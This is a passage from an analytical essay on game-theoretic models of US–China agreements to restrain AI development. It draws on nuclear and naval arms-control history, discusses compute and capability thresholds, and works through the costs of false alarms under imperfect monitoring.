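When the everyday benefits of basic AI are low, a large gap prevents a race, because a laggard with no hope of winning has little reason to compete. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If those benefits are higher, the laggard does research however far behind it is, and a very large gap may make the leader unwilling to share anything. The two can then avoid a race only if the gap is in a middle range, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

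In one example, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period, and the payoff is 1 a period for winning and −4 for losing. Research produces a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it. If the laggard is one unit behind, it prefers to race. If it is two units behind, both sides prefer the agreement. If it is three or more units behind, the leader stops sharing because it is likely to win anyway.

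Sharing a unit cuts what the leader earns from it from 0.9 to 0.45 a period, while losing the race instead of winning it would lower the leader's payoff by 5 a period. The leader will therefore keep sharing only while the laggard has a serious chance of winning. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would accept none. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of agreement easier to reach, whereas they made agreement harder in the repeated game with a decisive lead.

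#### What each side can hide

Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can't see what the other is doing. In one, the laggard can do research in secret while receiving the leader's technology. It can't use its discoveries widely without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the research. For some values of the model's variables, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. But the agreement holds if transformative AI is many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging, because a small chance of winning is then not worth the expense.

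In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't tell whether the leader is holding something back. The two could instead agree that the leader will hand over one unit at fixed intervals, whatever it has discovered. This deal can break down through bad luck. If the leader makes no discoveries for a while, the gap may close, and the leader will have nothing to share when the next transfer is due. The laggard can't tell this from cheating. Even so, the agreement is an equilibrium when discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

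These results come from numerical calculations, and in each version only one side is hiding something. The model also assumes that both states agree on what counts as a unit of knowledge, which would be difficult to negotiate.

#### What the bargain leaves out

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical precedent. Under the treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added the guarantees on civilian technology after states without the bomb objected to the draft. Several of those states could have built one within a decade. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could make them. Some studies find that states that receive technical assistance are more likely to pursue a weapon, but another finds that the prospect of assistance persuaded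 some states to join the treaty.

The leaders also kept their weapons under the treaty, which shows how little this kind of bargain restrains them. In the model, only the laggard stops, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. Once the leader gets there, neither side has further moves, and the laggard suffers the harm of losing. The agreement solves the commitment problem until then by holding the gap constant, but it does not protect the laggard afterwards. A Chinese official who feared American domination would have little reason to sign it without separate assurances about how the United States would use the technology. It might suit a state that sees losing as damaging but survivable.

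### Three unequal bargains

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. No state could use a veto to protect a rule-breaker. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then discuss controls.

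Either sequence required one side to trust the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote did not settle who should go first, and the plan was never carried out. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the period that radical schemes for control can win broad support when states face an existentially dangerous technology.

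The two governments also disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build its own bomb. It tested one four years after the attack on Hiroshima. The United States had little reason to offer better terms while it expected a long monopoly, and the Soviet Union had little reason to accept the American terms because it expected to have its own bomb soon. But Joseph Stalin might have rejected any plan that admitted foreign inspectors, so better terms might have made no difference.

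The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 froze a gap in naval strength for about fourteen years by limiting the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships to the ratio 5:5:3. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that agreement became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. Japan's delegation had asked for 70 per cent of the American total and settled for 60. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that his country would fall further behind in an unrestricted race against a much larger economy. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home.

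Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio set by the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and their influence grew after a further treaty in 1930. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, leaving the other powers time to respond before the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By 1934 Japan's economy and its ambitions in China had grown, and it was less willing to accept its share. The treaty had no means of adjusting the ratio as circumstances changed. An agreement that freezes a gap between a leader and a laggard probably needs regular renegotiation or a short term.

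The SALT I Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 missile launchers, counting silos and submarine tubes together, and the United States 1,710. The United States could accept the lower ceiling because it led in areas the agreement did not cover. It had about three times as many long-range bombers, and it had begun to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, which the Soviet Union had not yet done.

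This balance was hard to defend in the United States. In 1972 Congress passed a resolution from Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not leave the country with inferior numbers, and SALT II set equal ceilings. The American lead in warheads per missile also proved temporary. An AI agreement that gave one country a higher limit on chips and the other an offsetting advantage elsewhere would face the same complaint, and that advantage might disappear even faster.

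### How far behind China is

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that month that Chinese models might be only months behind. Such estimates go out of date quickly, and they compare released models, so they leave out any that companies keep for internal use. They also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. Gan distinguishes this lag from catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead.

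The gap in compute looks wider. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified and China about 15 per cent, though its data covered only a minority of the world's total. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. The controls also encourage China to build up its own chip industry, so their long-term effect on the gap is harder to judge.

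On one view, China is close enough to think it can catch up. A lag of a few months supports this, as does the Chinese government's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. But some people in the Chinese industry are less confident. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. He pointed to the shortage of computing power, which left Chinese companies little for research after serving their customers.

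If the optimists are right, China may be too close behind the United States to accept the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe. Tighter chip controls might make it more willing by widening the gap, but they could also convince Washington that it needs no agreement. A wide gap could lead to the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, in which only the laggard races. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022) are more optimistic about some laggards. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

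The United States could also relax chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as sharing. Trump's idea of letting China buy older Blackwell chips resembles the leader's half of their bargain, but without any Chinese restraint in return. Chips are riskier to share than tested discoveries, because China could use the chips for the research it had promised not to do.

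### Reassurance from the state ahead

A leader could also try to make its promises more believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it had a decisive lead. The aim is to make a preventive attack by a rival less likely. Restraint here applies to how the United States uses the technology, so it could still build it.

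They identify two difficulties. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Second, a government's intentions can change, through an election or because its leaders become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. Evidence that today's officials mean well is little help in predicting either change.

In the basic model, the laggard doesn't know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. The leader makes a public promise, and the laggard decides whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. If the penalty for breaking the promise is smaller than the gain from dominance, an aggressive leader will make the same promise as a restrained one and break it later. Spending money up front to show goodwill does not help, because an aggressive leader would spend it too. The promise is credible only if the penalty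 for breaking it is larger than the gain from dominance.

That penalty could be very large. Suppose, as before, that a decisive lead is worth 10 a round, against 2.5 under mutual restraint. At δ = 0.9 the difference adds up to 75, thirty times the yearly benefit of the agreement. Criticism from voters or foreign governments is unlikely to do a dominant state that much harm.

Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The country could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. Patell and Guest admit that these ideas are speculative and far outside current policy, and that the United States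 seems very unlikely to accept them today. For the near term, they suggest regular diplomacy, built-in rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and more say for Congress over the use of force.

The weaker measures may still be useful if Chinese officials doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse it. A modest increase in confidence could then be enough to prevent an attack. If the officials think China would eventually catch up, the reassurance only has to last until then. This is a reasonable argument about preventing war, but a less convincing reason for China to stop developing AI, because a state that gives up the race depends on the leader's goodwill for much longer.

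### Whether the laggard should pause first

Some people argue that the laggard should pause first. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a race in which the winner either takes control of the world or loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. A laggard that is certain to lose might as well lose with a lower risk of catastrophe, so it pauses and proves that it has. The leader, no longer under pressure, can then pause too, until the laggard resumes or the risk has fallen as far as the leader thinks it can.

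Under Gan's payoffs, a laggard's unilateral pause can lead to a mutual one without a treaty. A state that holds back alone gets 0.6, so the laggard does better to pause than to race if it expects less than a third of strategic control from a race. Once the laggard has paused, the leader gets 3.2 by racing alone. The leader does better to pause too if it can keep at least about 2.8 of the 4 units of control while both hold back.

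Pausing makes sense for the laggard only if it is nearly sure that it will lose and that second place is worth little. If a second-rate superintelligence could still defend the country, pausing would give up that defense. The laggard also has to prefer the leader's victory to a catastrophe, which a very hostile government might not. And a laggard that pauses while the leader continues gradually loses the threat that could have won it concessions.

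The post's author withdrew most of the argument in May 2026, saying that AI progress might not be smooth enough for the scenario to play out and that a short pause seems nowhere near enough to make superintelligence safe. The first reason weakens the laggard's case for going first more than the second does. If progress comes in sudden jumps, a laggard a few months behind can't be sure it would lose, and a leader can't be sure it could pause safely. China seems far from the hopeless position the argument requires. If chip controls eventually put it there, it might have reason to pause alone, but Washington would then have less reason to offer anything in return.

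## Bright lines and thresholds

Whichever state moves first, both need to know what counts as restraint. No court will settle disputes over the terms, so the two governments have to interpret them the same way. This is much easier with some limits than with others.

### Why a line that stands out is easier to keep

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. Two people who have to divide $100 this way, and who get nothing if their claims total more than $100, can usually manage it by each claiming $50. Game theorists call this a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out.

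Schelling argued that focal points also matter when the two sides can talk. In most bargains, each side would accept a range of outcomes rather than have no deal, and each knows this about the other. A side can therefore hold firm only at a point where the other expects it to. An army that retreats to a river can convince its enemy that it will make a stand there, but if it retreats a mile further, it has no equally convincing place to stop. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can stop there, but one who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. Even an arbitrary line can be defended if there is no other obvious place to stop.

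One of Schelling's examples is poison gas, which Britain and Germany both had in the Second World War but did not use against each other. He thought this agreement was largely tacit, and that "no gas" may have been the only rule that could have worked. "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning might have been fairer, but neither side could be sure that the other had the same rule in mind. He made the same point about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in part in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), since if a rule allows ten of them, either side can ask why not eleven.

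Simplicity doesn't give either side a reason to comply. Schelling thought the threat of reciprocal use enforced the restraint on gas, and that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited gas, only provided an agreement both sides could keep if they chose. It is hard to tell how much the simplicity of "no gas" mattered, since fear of retaliation might have been enough without it. Schelling also said his analysis shows where to look for workable terms, not how likely the two sides are to agree on them.

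Gan's payoffs show why a limit that is a matter of degree is hard to defend. Suppose one state moves from restraint to racing in ten equal steps, and the payoffs change in proportion. Each step lowers the other state's payoff by 0.19, a tenth of the difference between C (2.5) and S (0.6). If that state can reply only by ending the agreement, which would cut its payoff to 1.0, it will tolerate seven steps, which leave it with 1.17, and respond only to the eighth, which would leave it with 0.98. The offender can work this out and take all seven. With a rule like "no gas", a state that ignores the first breach has no obvious later point at which to object. Both sides know this, so the threat to respond to the first breach is more credible.

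An obvious line can still be unfair. Schelling warned that the only solution both sides can coordinate on may discriminate against one of them.

### Two limits on nuclear testing

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, so nobody could expect to hide one. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect and could be mistaken for earthquakes. Neither superpower has tested in the atmosphere since.

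The line was slightly unclear because some large underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders. The two governments complained to each other about this several times, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, a memoir by a Soviet negotiator (Timerbaev, 2007). But the leaks were accidents, and neither side claimed that the treaty allowed it to test in the open. The ban was also easy to keep, since both countries could continue developing warheads underground.

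The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nothing in physics or geography makes that number a natural limit. Timerbaev recalls that the delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the limit. Soviet agencies had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

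William Hyland, a former deputy to Henry Kissinger, told Timerbaev ten years later how the leaders chose the limit. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that was too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. President Nixon then proposed 150 at the Moscow summit, and Brezhnev accepted it while Gromyko was still arguing for 200. Timerbaev was not in the room but considers the account fairly reliable.

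Each side estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves its explosions produced. American scientists had calibrated their formula at the Nevada test site, where hot, geologically young rock absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, has old, cold rock that absorbs less, so the same explosion looks larger there. In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct for the difference. Critics saw this as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that failing to account properly for geology had led to false accusations of cheating. Also in 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

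The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, supports Evernden and Marsh. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have a best yield estimate above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same methods put about as many American tests over it. Honest compliance would produce such results, because about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure slightly above the limit.

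The Defense Department had told the Senate that its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that three such tests had about 1 chance in 64,000 of all measuring that low. These odds assume random errors. A country could exploit a formula that consistently underestimated yields, so both sides needed to calibrate their formulas against explosions of known size.

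The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct testing area. But the exchange was due only when the treaty was ratified, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. Many experts also questioned the value of the data, because neither side could check the yields the other reported.

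According to the encyclopaedia entry *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The allowance was sensible, but it added another question of degree, because each side had to judge which breaches were slight. The dispute ended only after each country let the other's experts measure a test on its territory. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

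On the available evidence, both governments kept to the 150-kiloton limit throughout, so governments can keep to a limit even when the number doesn't stand out. But for much of that time Soviet compliance did little to reassure Washington. Both countries also gave up little by keeping to the limit, since, as Timerbaev notes, they had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s.

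An exception for peaceful explosions took much longer to settle than the limit itself. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals and create underground storage, and wanted to continue. Since a peaceful explosion can't be distinguished from a weapons test, the negotiators spent another year and a half on a separate treaty with detailed rules for observers. An AI agreement with exceptions for useful research would raise the same difficulty.

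### Candidate lines for AI

#### A compute threshold

The most detailed compute limits come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett is one of them. Their draft of November 2025 puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition and sets these limits:

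| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, using only approved methods |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The ban would have ruled out several models that already existed, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A numerical limit avoids disputes over what a phrase such as "dangerous training" means, and Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for this reason. But the test ban dispute was about measurement, and the numerical limit did not prevent it.

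A power of ten stands out slightly more than 150 does, and Schelling noted that negotiators are drawn to round numbers. Still, nothing changes in kind at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues describe their figures as guesses that need further study. A FLOP limit also needs many definitions. The draft has to specify the numerical precision at which to count operations, and whether fine-tuning and large searches for better training settings count as training. The two governments could disagree about each definition, just as countries could have disagreed about what a rule allowing "some gas" permitted.

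Neither state could observe the total from outside, so the draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

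The line loses its meaning as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which is the slowest rate in Barnett's more recent range. Even at that rate, a model that needs the full 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement starts soon becomes much cheaper to match:

| Years after the start | FLOP needed to match the model | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
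| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, an undeclared cluster could do in nine days a job that was expected to take two years when the agreement began. A developer that used the full 10²⁴ FLOP could build a model that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, a factor of 60 a year, the two-year job would take about 12 days after a single year.

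For this reason the draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would slow the decline if both states complied. It lets a technical body lower the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both Washington and Beijing approve it. Each reduction would therefore reopen negotiations over the limits. The two states could instead agree on a schedule of reductions at the start, but algorithmic progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress in one step.

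#### A capability threshold

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability limit would keep its meaning even as algorithms become more efficient. "No superintelligence" is also about as simple to state as "no poison gas".

The two governments might disagree about whether a system had crossed the line, and might find out too late. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test. It therefore assumes that anyone who trains above the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the agreement workable, but it means the line both sides have to watch is the compute threshold.

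Narrower capabilities are easier to test, but usually only once a model exists. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. By then, the model would already have crossed a capability limit set just below that level. China would also have had to rely on an American company to report the result. Test scores depend on how hard the testers try, so a state could keep its scores under the limit by testing badly.

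#### A full halt

"No training" is the closest AI equivalent to "no gas". It leaves no number to argue over and doesn't need adjusting as algorithms improve, although developers could still get more out of existing models through better prompts and tools.

A halt would be hard to observe because data centres would still run existing models for customers, which looks much like training from outside. Shutting down all AI data centres in both countries would visibly reduce electricity use, but it would also remove services that their economies already use. Any exception brings back a question of degree. Scher and colleagues call their plan a halt, but it allows small training runs and provides for exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. They also say that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers.

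A halt would also favour the United States, because it would preserve the US lead over China. In the earlier example, only China had reason to cheat on such terms, so China may find a halt hard to keep, even though it is the easiest line to recognise.

#### A ban on named uses

States have banned particular uses of a technology before. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but does not ban other military lasers. A ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons would be just as easy to state, and better algorithms would not change its meaning.

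Such a ban works best when the other side can see a breach. Soldiers know when someone has used gas against them, but a country under missile attack can't tell whether a person or a program chose the targets. Bans on uses the other side can't see therefore depend almost entirely on each side's willingness to comply.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the US–China dialogue could define red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the two governments can manage yet. They would start with regular exchanges between technical experts and consider red lines only after these exchanges had restored some trust.

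### Two statements on human control

Xi has reached an understanding about human control of military AI with each of the last two American presidents. In November 2024, he and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In November 2026, according to Bessent, he and Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

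The 2024 line is fairly bright, because it covers one kind of weapon and one decision, which few people in either country can make. But it does not define what human control requires. A president who has five minutes to approve a launch that one AI system recommends, based on warnings that another has interpreted, has only formal control.

The 2026 understanding is much vaguer. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. His account was inconsistent. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could cover every drone strike, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which could exclude most of them. Neither phrase makes clear what counts as major, or whether a person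 has to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

Nobody monitors either understanding. Checking them would mean inspecting the command systems that both countries guard most closely, and neither government has proposed such inspections. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

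MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the 2024 statement only expressed what each side wanted anyway. Neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and they negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it. Their argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, since a leader gains little by giving up the power to decide on a launch. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the statement a good model for the new dialogue because it doesn't require either side to trade anything.

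The argument is weaker for ordinary military operations, where speed can be an advantage. Liao says that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. If the 2026 understanding required an officer to approve every strike, both militaries could lose some of that speed. If it only requires a human to order the operation, both probably comply already. Bessent also said that both sides agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, which is closer to the looser reading.

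A commitment that leaders can make without giving anything up can become harder to break over time. In passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling argues that the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea set a precedent that strengthened as the years passed. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson could point to nineteen years without nuclear use as a reason for caution. Human control could gain some of the same status, so that any leader who abandoned it would suffer politically. But the passing years are less likely to build the same confidence, because neither government can see whether the other has kept a human in charge, while everyone could see that nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

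## Cooperation when cheating is hard to see

Most limits on AI would be easier to check than the pledges on human control, but harder to check than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Each side would see ambiguous signs of cheating, such as a jump in a data centre's electricity use. The calculations for repeated games have so far assumed that a state always notices a breach and never mistakes compliance for one. Without that assumption, an agreement has a drawback even when both sides are honest.

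### Punishment when nobody cheated

Economists first studied this problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that secretly agree to hold down output so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when another firm cheats and when customers happen to buy less. The firms can keep the cartel going by following a rule that whenever the price drops below a set level, they all go back to competing for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

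If the rule works, nobody cheats, so every price war starts because demand was weak. The firms know this and have to fight the price war anyway, because if they trusted each other and let a low price pass, any firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed a general method for finding the best agreement when players see only imperfect signs of each other's actions. A player complies today because a good sign leads to a better future than a bad one. Each of those futures must be one the players could sustain in the same way, so an endless game reduces to a series of one-period problems. They also found that the best agreements can rely on extreme futures alone, which they call a "bang-bang" property.

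Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that two players who always act alike need only two possible futures, full cooperation and a permanent end to it. If ending cooperation after every bad sign is too harsh, they can ignore most of them, chosen at random.

### What false alarms cost

This example uses the running payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) and a discount factor of 0.95. In each round, there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if both states comply, and a 60 per cent chance of an alarm if one of them cheats. Both governments see the alarm, but it doesn't show who caused it.

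Without false alarms, permanent restraint is worth 2.5/0.05 = 50 to each state, and permanent racing is worth 1.0/0.05 = 20. Now suppose that both race for ever after any alarm. The value of the agreement, V, is this round's payoff plus the discounted value of what follows:

V = 2.5 + 0.95 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 20),

which gives V = 3.45/0.0975, or about 35.4. On average the first false alarm comes after 20 rounds, and it ends an agreement that neither side broke. The threat is also much stronger than it needs to be, because a state that cheated for one round could expect only 28.0.

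If an alarm leads to just one round of racing, after which both go back to restraint, the equation becomes

V = 2.5 + 0.95 × [0.95V + 0.05 × (1.0 + 0.95V)],

and V is about 48.6. Each alarm now costs a state about 1.43, the difference between 48.6 and the 1.0 + 0.95 × 48.6 that it gets if the next round is a race. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 60 per cent, and the punishment comes a round later, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.95 × 0.55 × 1.43, or about 0.75. The gain from cheating is 0.7. One round of racing is therefore just enough.

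It stops being enough if the chance of detection falls below about 56 per cent. The two states then need longer punishments, which also follow false alarms:

| Chance of detecting a breach in a round | Rounds of racing needed after an alarm | Value of the agreement to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 48.6 |
| 40% | 2 | 47.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 46.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 44.7 |
| 10% | 50 | 36.0 |

The agreement loses little value as the chance of detecting cheating falls from 60 to 30 per cent, but it loses much more as that chance approaches the chance of a false alarm. If the chance of detection is below about 9.8 per cent, even the threat of permanent racing is too weak to deter cheating. More frequent false alarms do similar damage. If they came in 15 per cent of rounds and detection stayed at 60 per cent, the states would need to race for two rounds after each alarm, and the agreement would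 be worth 43.5.

Wolitzky derives a formula for the smallest possible cost of false alarms in a similar game. With Gan's payoffs, it works out at

0.7 × false-alarm rate / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

a round, or about 0.064 at the original rates. The discount factor doesn't appear in it. More patient governments can punish less often, but each punishment costs them more because they care more about the future it takes away. Patience therefore helps to keep an agreement alive without making false alarms any cheaper. Only better evidence does that.

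The two states could get better evidence by acting only when two sources both indicate cheating. Suppose satellites and informants each produce alarms at the original rates, and their errors are independent. Both would give false alarms in 0.25 per cent of rounds, and both would catch a real breach 36 per cent of the time. The states would need to race for two rounds after each double alarm, but the agreement would be worth 49.9. The method fails if the errors have a common cause. In the dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields, for example, a formula that took too little account of geology repeatedly overstated the yields.

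It also helps to know who caused an alarm. In another version of Wolitzky's game, each player's conduct produces its own signal, and the suspected player pays the other a fixed sum. With Gan's payoffs, a payment worth about 1.3 would deter cheating. Payments between honest states would cancel out on average, so the agreement would keep its full value of 50. When either side could have caused the alarm, the states can't use such payments, and any punishment has to hurt both.

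In these figures, a breach brings only one round's advantage. If it also had a 1 per cent chance of winning a permanent lead worth 3.2 a round, a single round of racing would no longer deter it. Permanent racing would still deter it if that chance was below about 20 per cent, or about 66 per cent if both sides saw every breach and there were no false alarms. A government that fears its rival could gain a decisive lead may therefore insist on harsh punishments, although these also do the most damage after a false alarm.

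### Secret evidence and quick reports

In this example, both governments see every alarm. In practice, much of the evidence would come from spies and intercepted messages, and each side would keep it secret. Suppose American intelligence picks up a sign of cheating that Beijing doesn't know about. If Washington believes that the agreement gives China good reason to comply, it will probably assume the sign is a false alarm. It will also hesitate to race in response, because Beijing would see an unprovoked breach. But if Washington ignores such signs, China can cheat without consequences.

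Game theorists call it private monitoring when players have different information about what each has done. Wolitzky treats this as a harder problem than noise alone, because neither player can be sure what the other will do next. A joint commission like the one under the ABM Treaty can help, because when one side raises a suspicion there, both sides know about it.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that when monitoring is imperfect and players are patient, giving them accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder. One reason is that each report rests on less evidence, so an honest player is more likely to look guilty.

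Wolitzky's examples show that the kind of evidence matters too. If cheating makes a damning event more likely, such as a whistleblower coming forward, that event is strong evidence whenever it happens, so cooperation can survive even if the players review the evidence constantly. If compliance instead makes a reassuring event more likely, such as a successful spot check, its absence over a few days is almost no evidence of cheating. In that case, with very frequent reviews, the players can't sustain any cooperation by punishing each other equally. This suggests that an AI agreement based on noisy readings should judge them over months. But these models leave out breakouts, and a cheat could get ahead while the other state waits months to judge the readings.

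### Why states refuse inspections that would clear them

States rarely agree to more inspection, even though it could make cheating easier to detect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

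In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. Monitoring makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. An agreement is therefore possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own arms.

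In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however tempting and quick cheating was. The two sides could then monitor each other perfectly. A side that cheated would arm only as fast as it would have without an agreement, and its rival would know at once and respond as fast as it would have anyway, so neither would be worse off for having signed.

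That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the prospect of a decisive lead can make restraint impossible. The earlier calculations assumed that a cheat gets a full round's head start, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can make only modest progress before the other reacts. Their result would hold for AI only if the victim of a breach could restart its own programme with almost no delay.

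#### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

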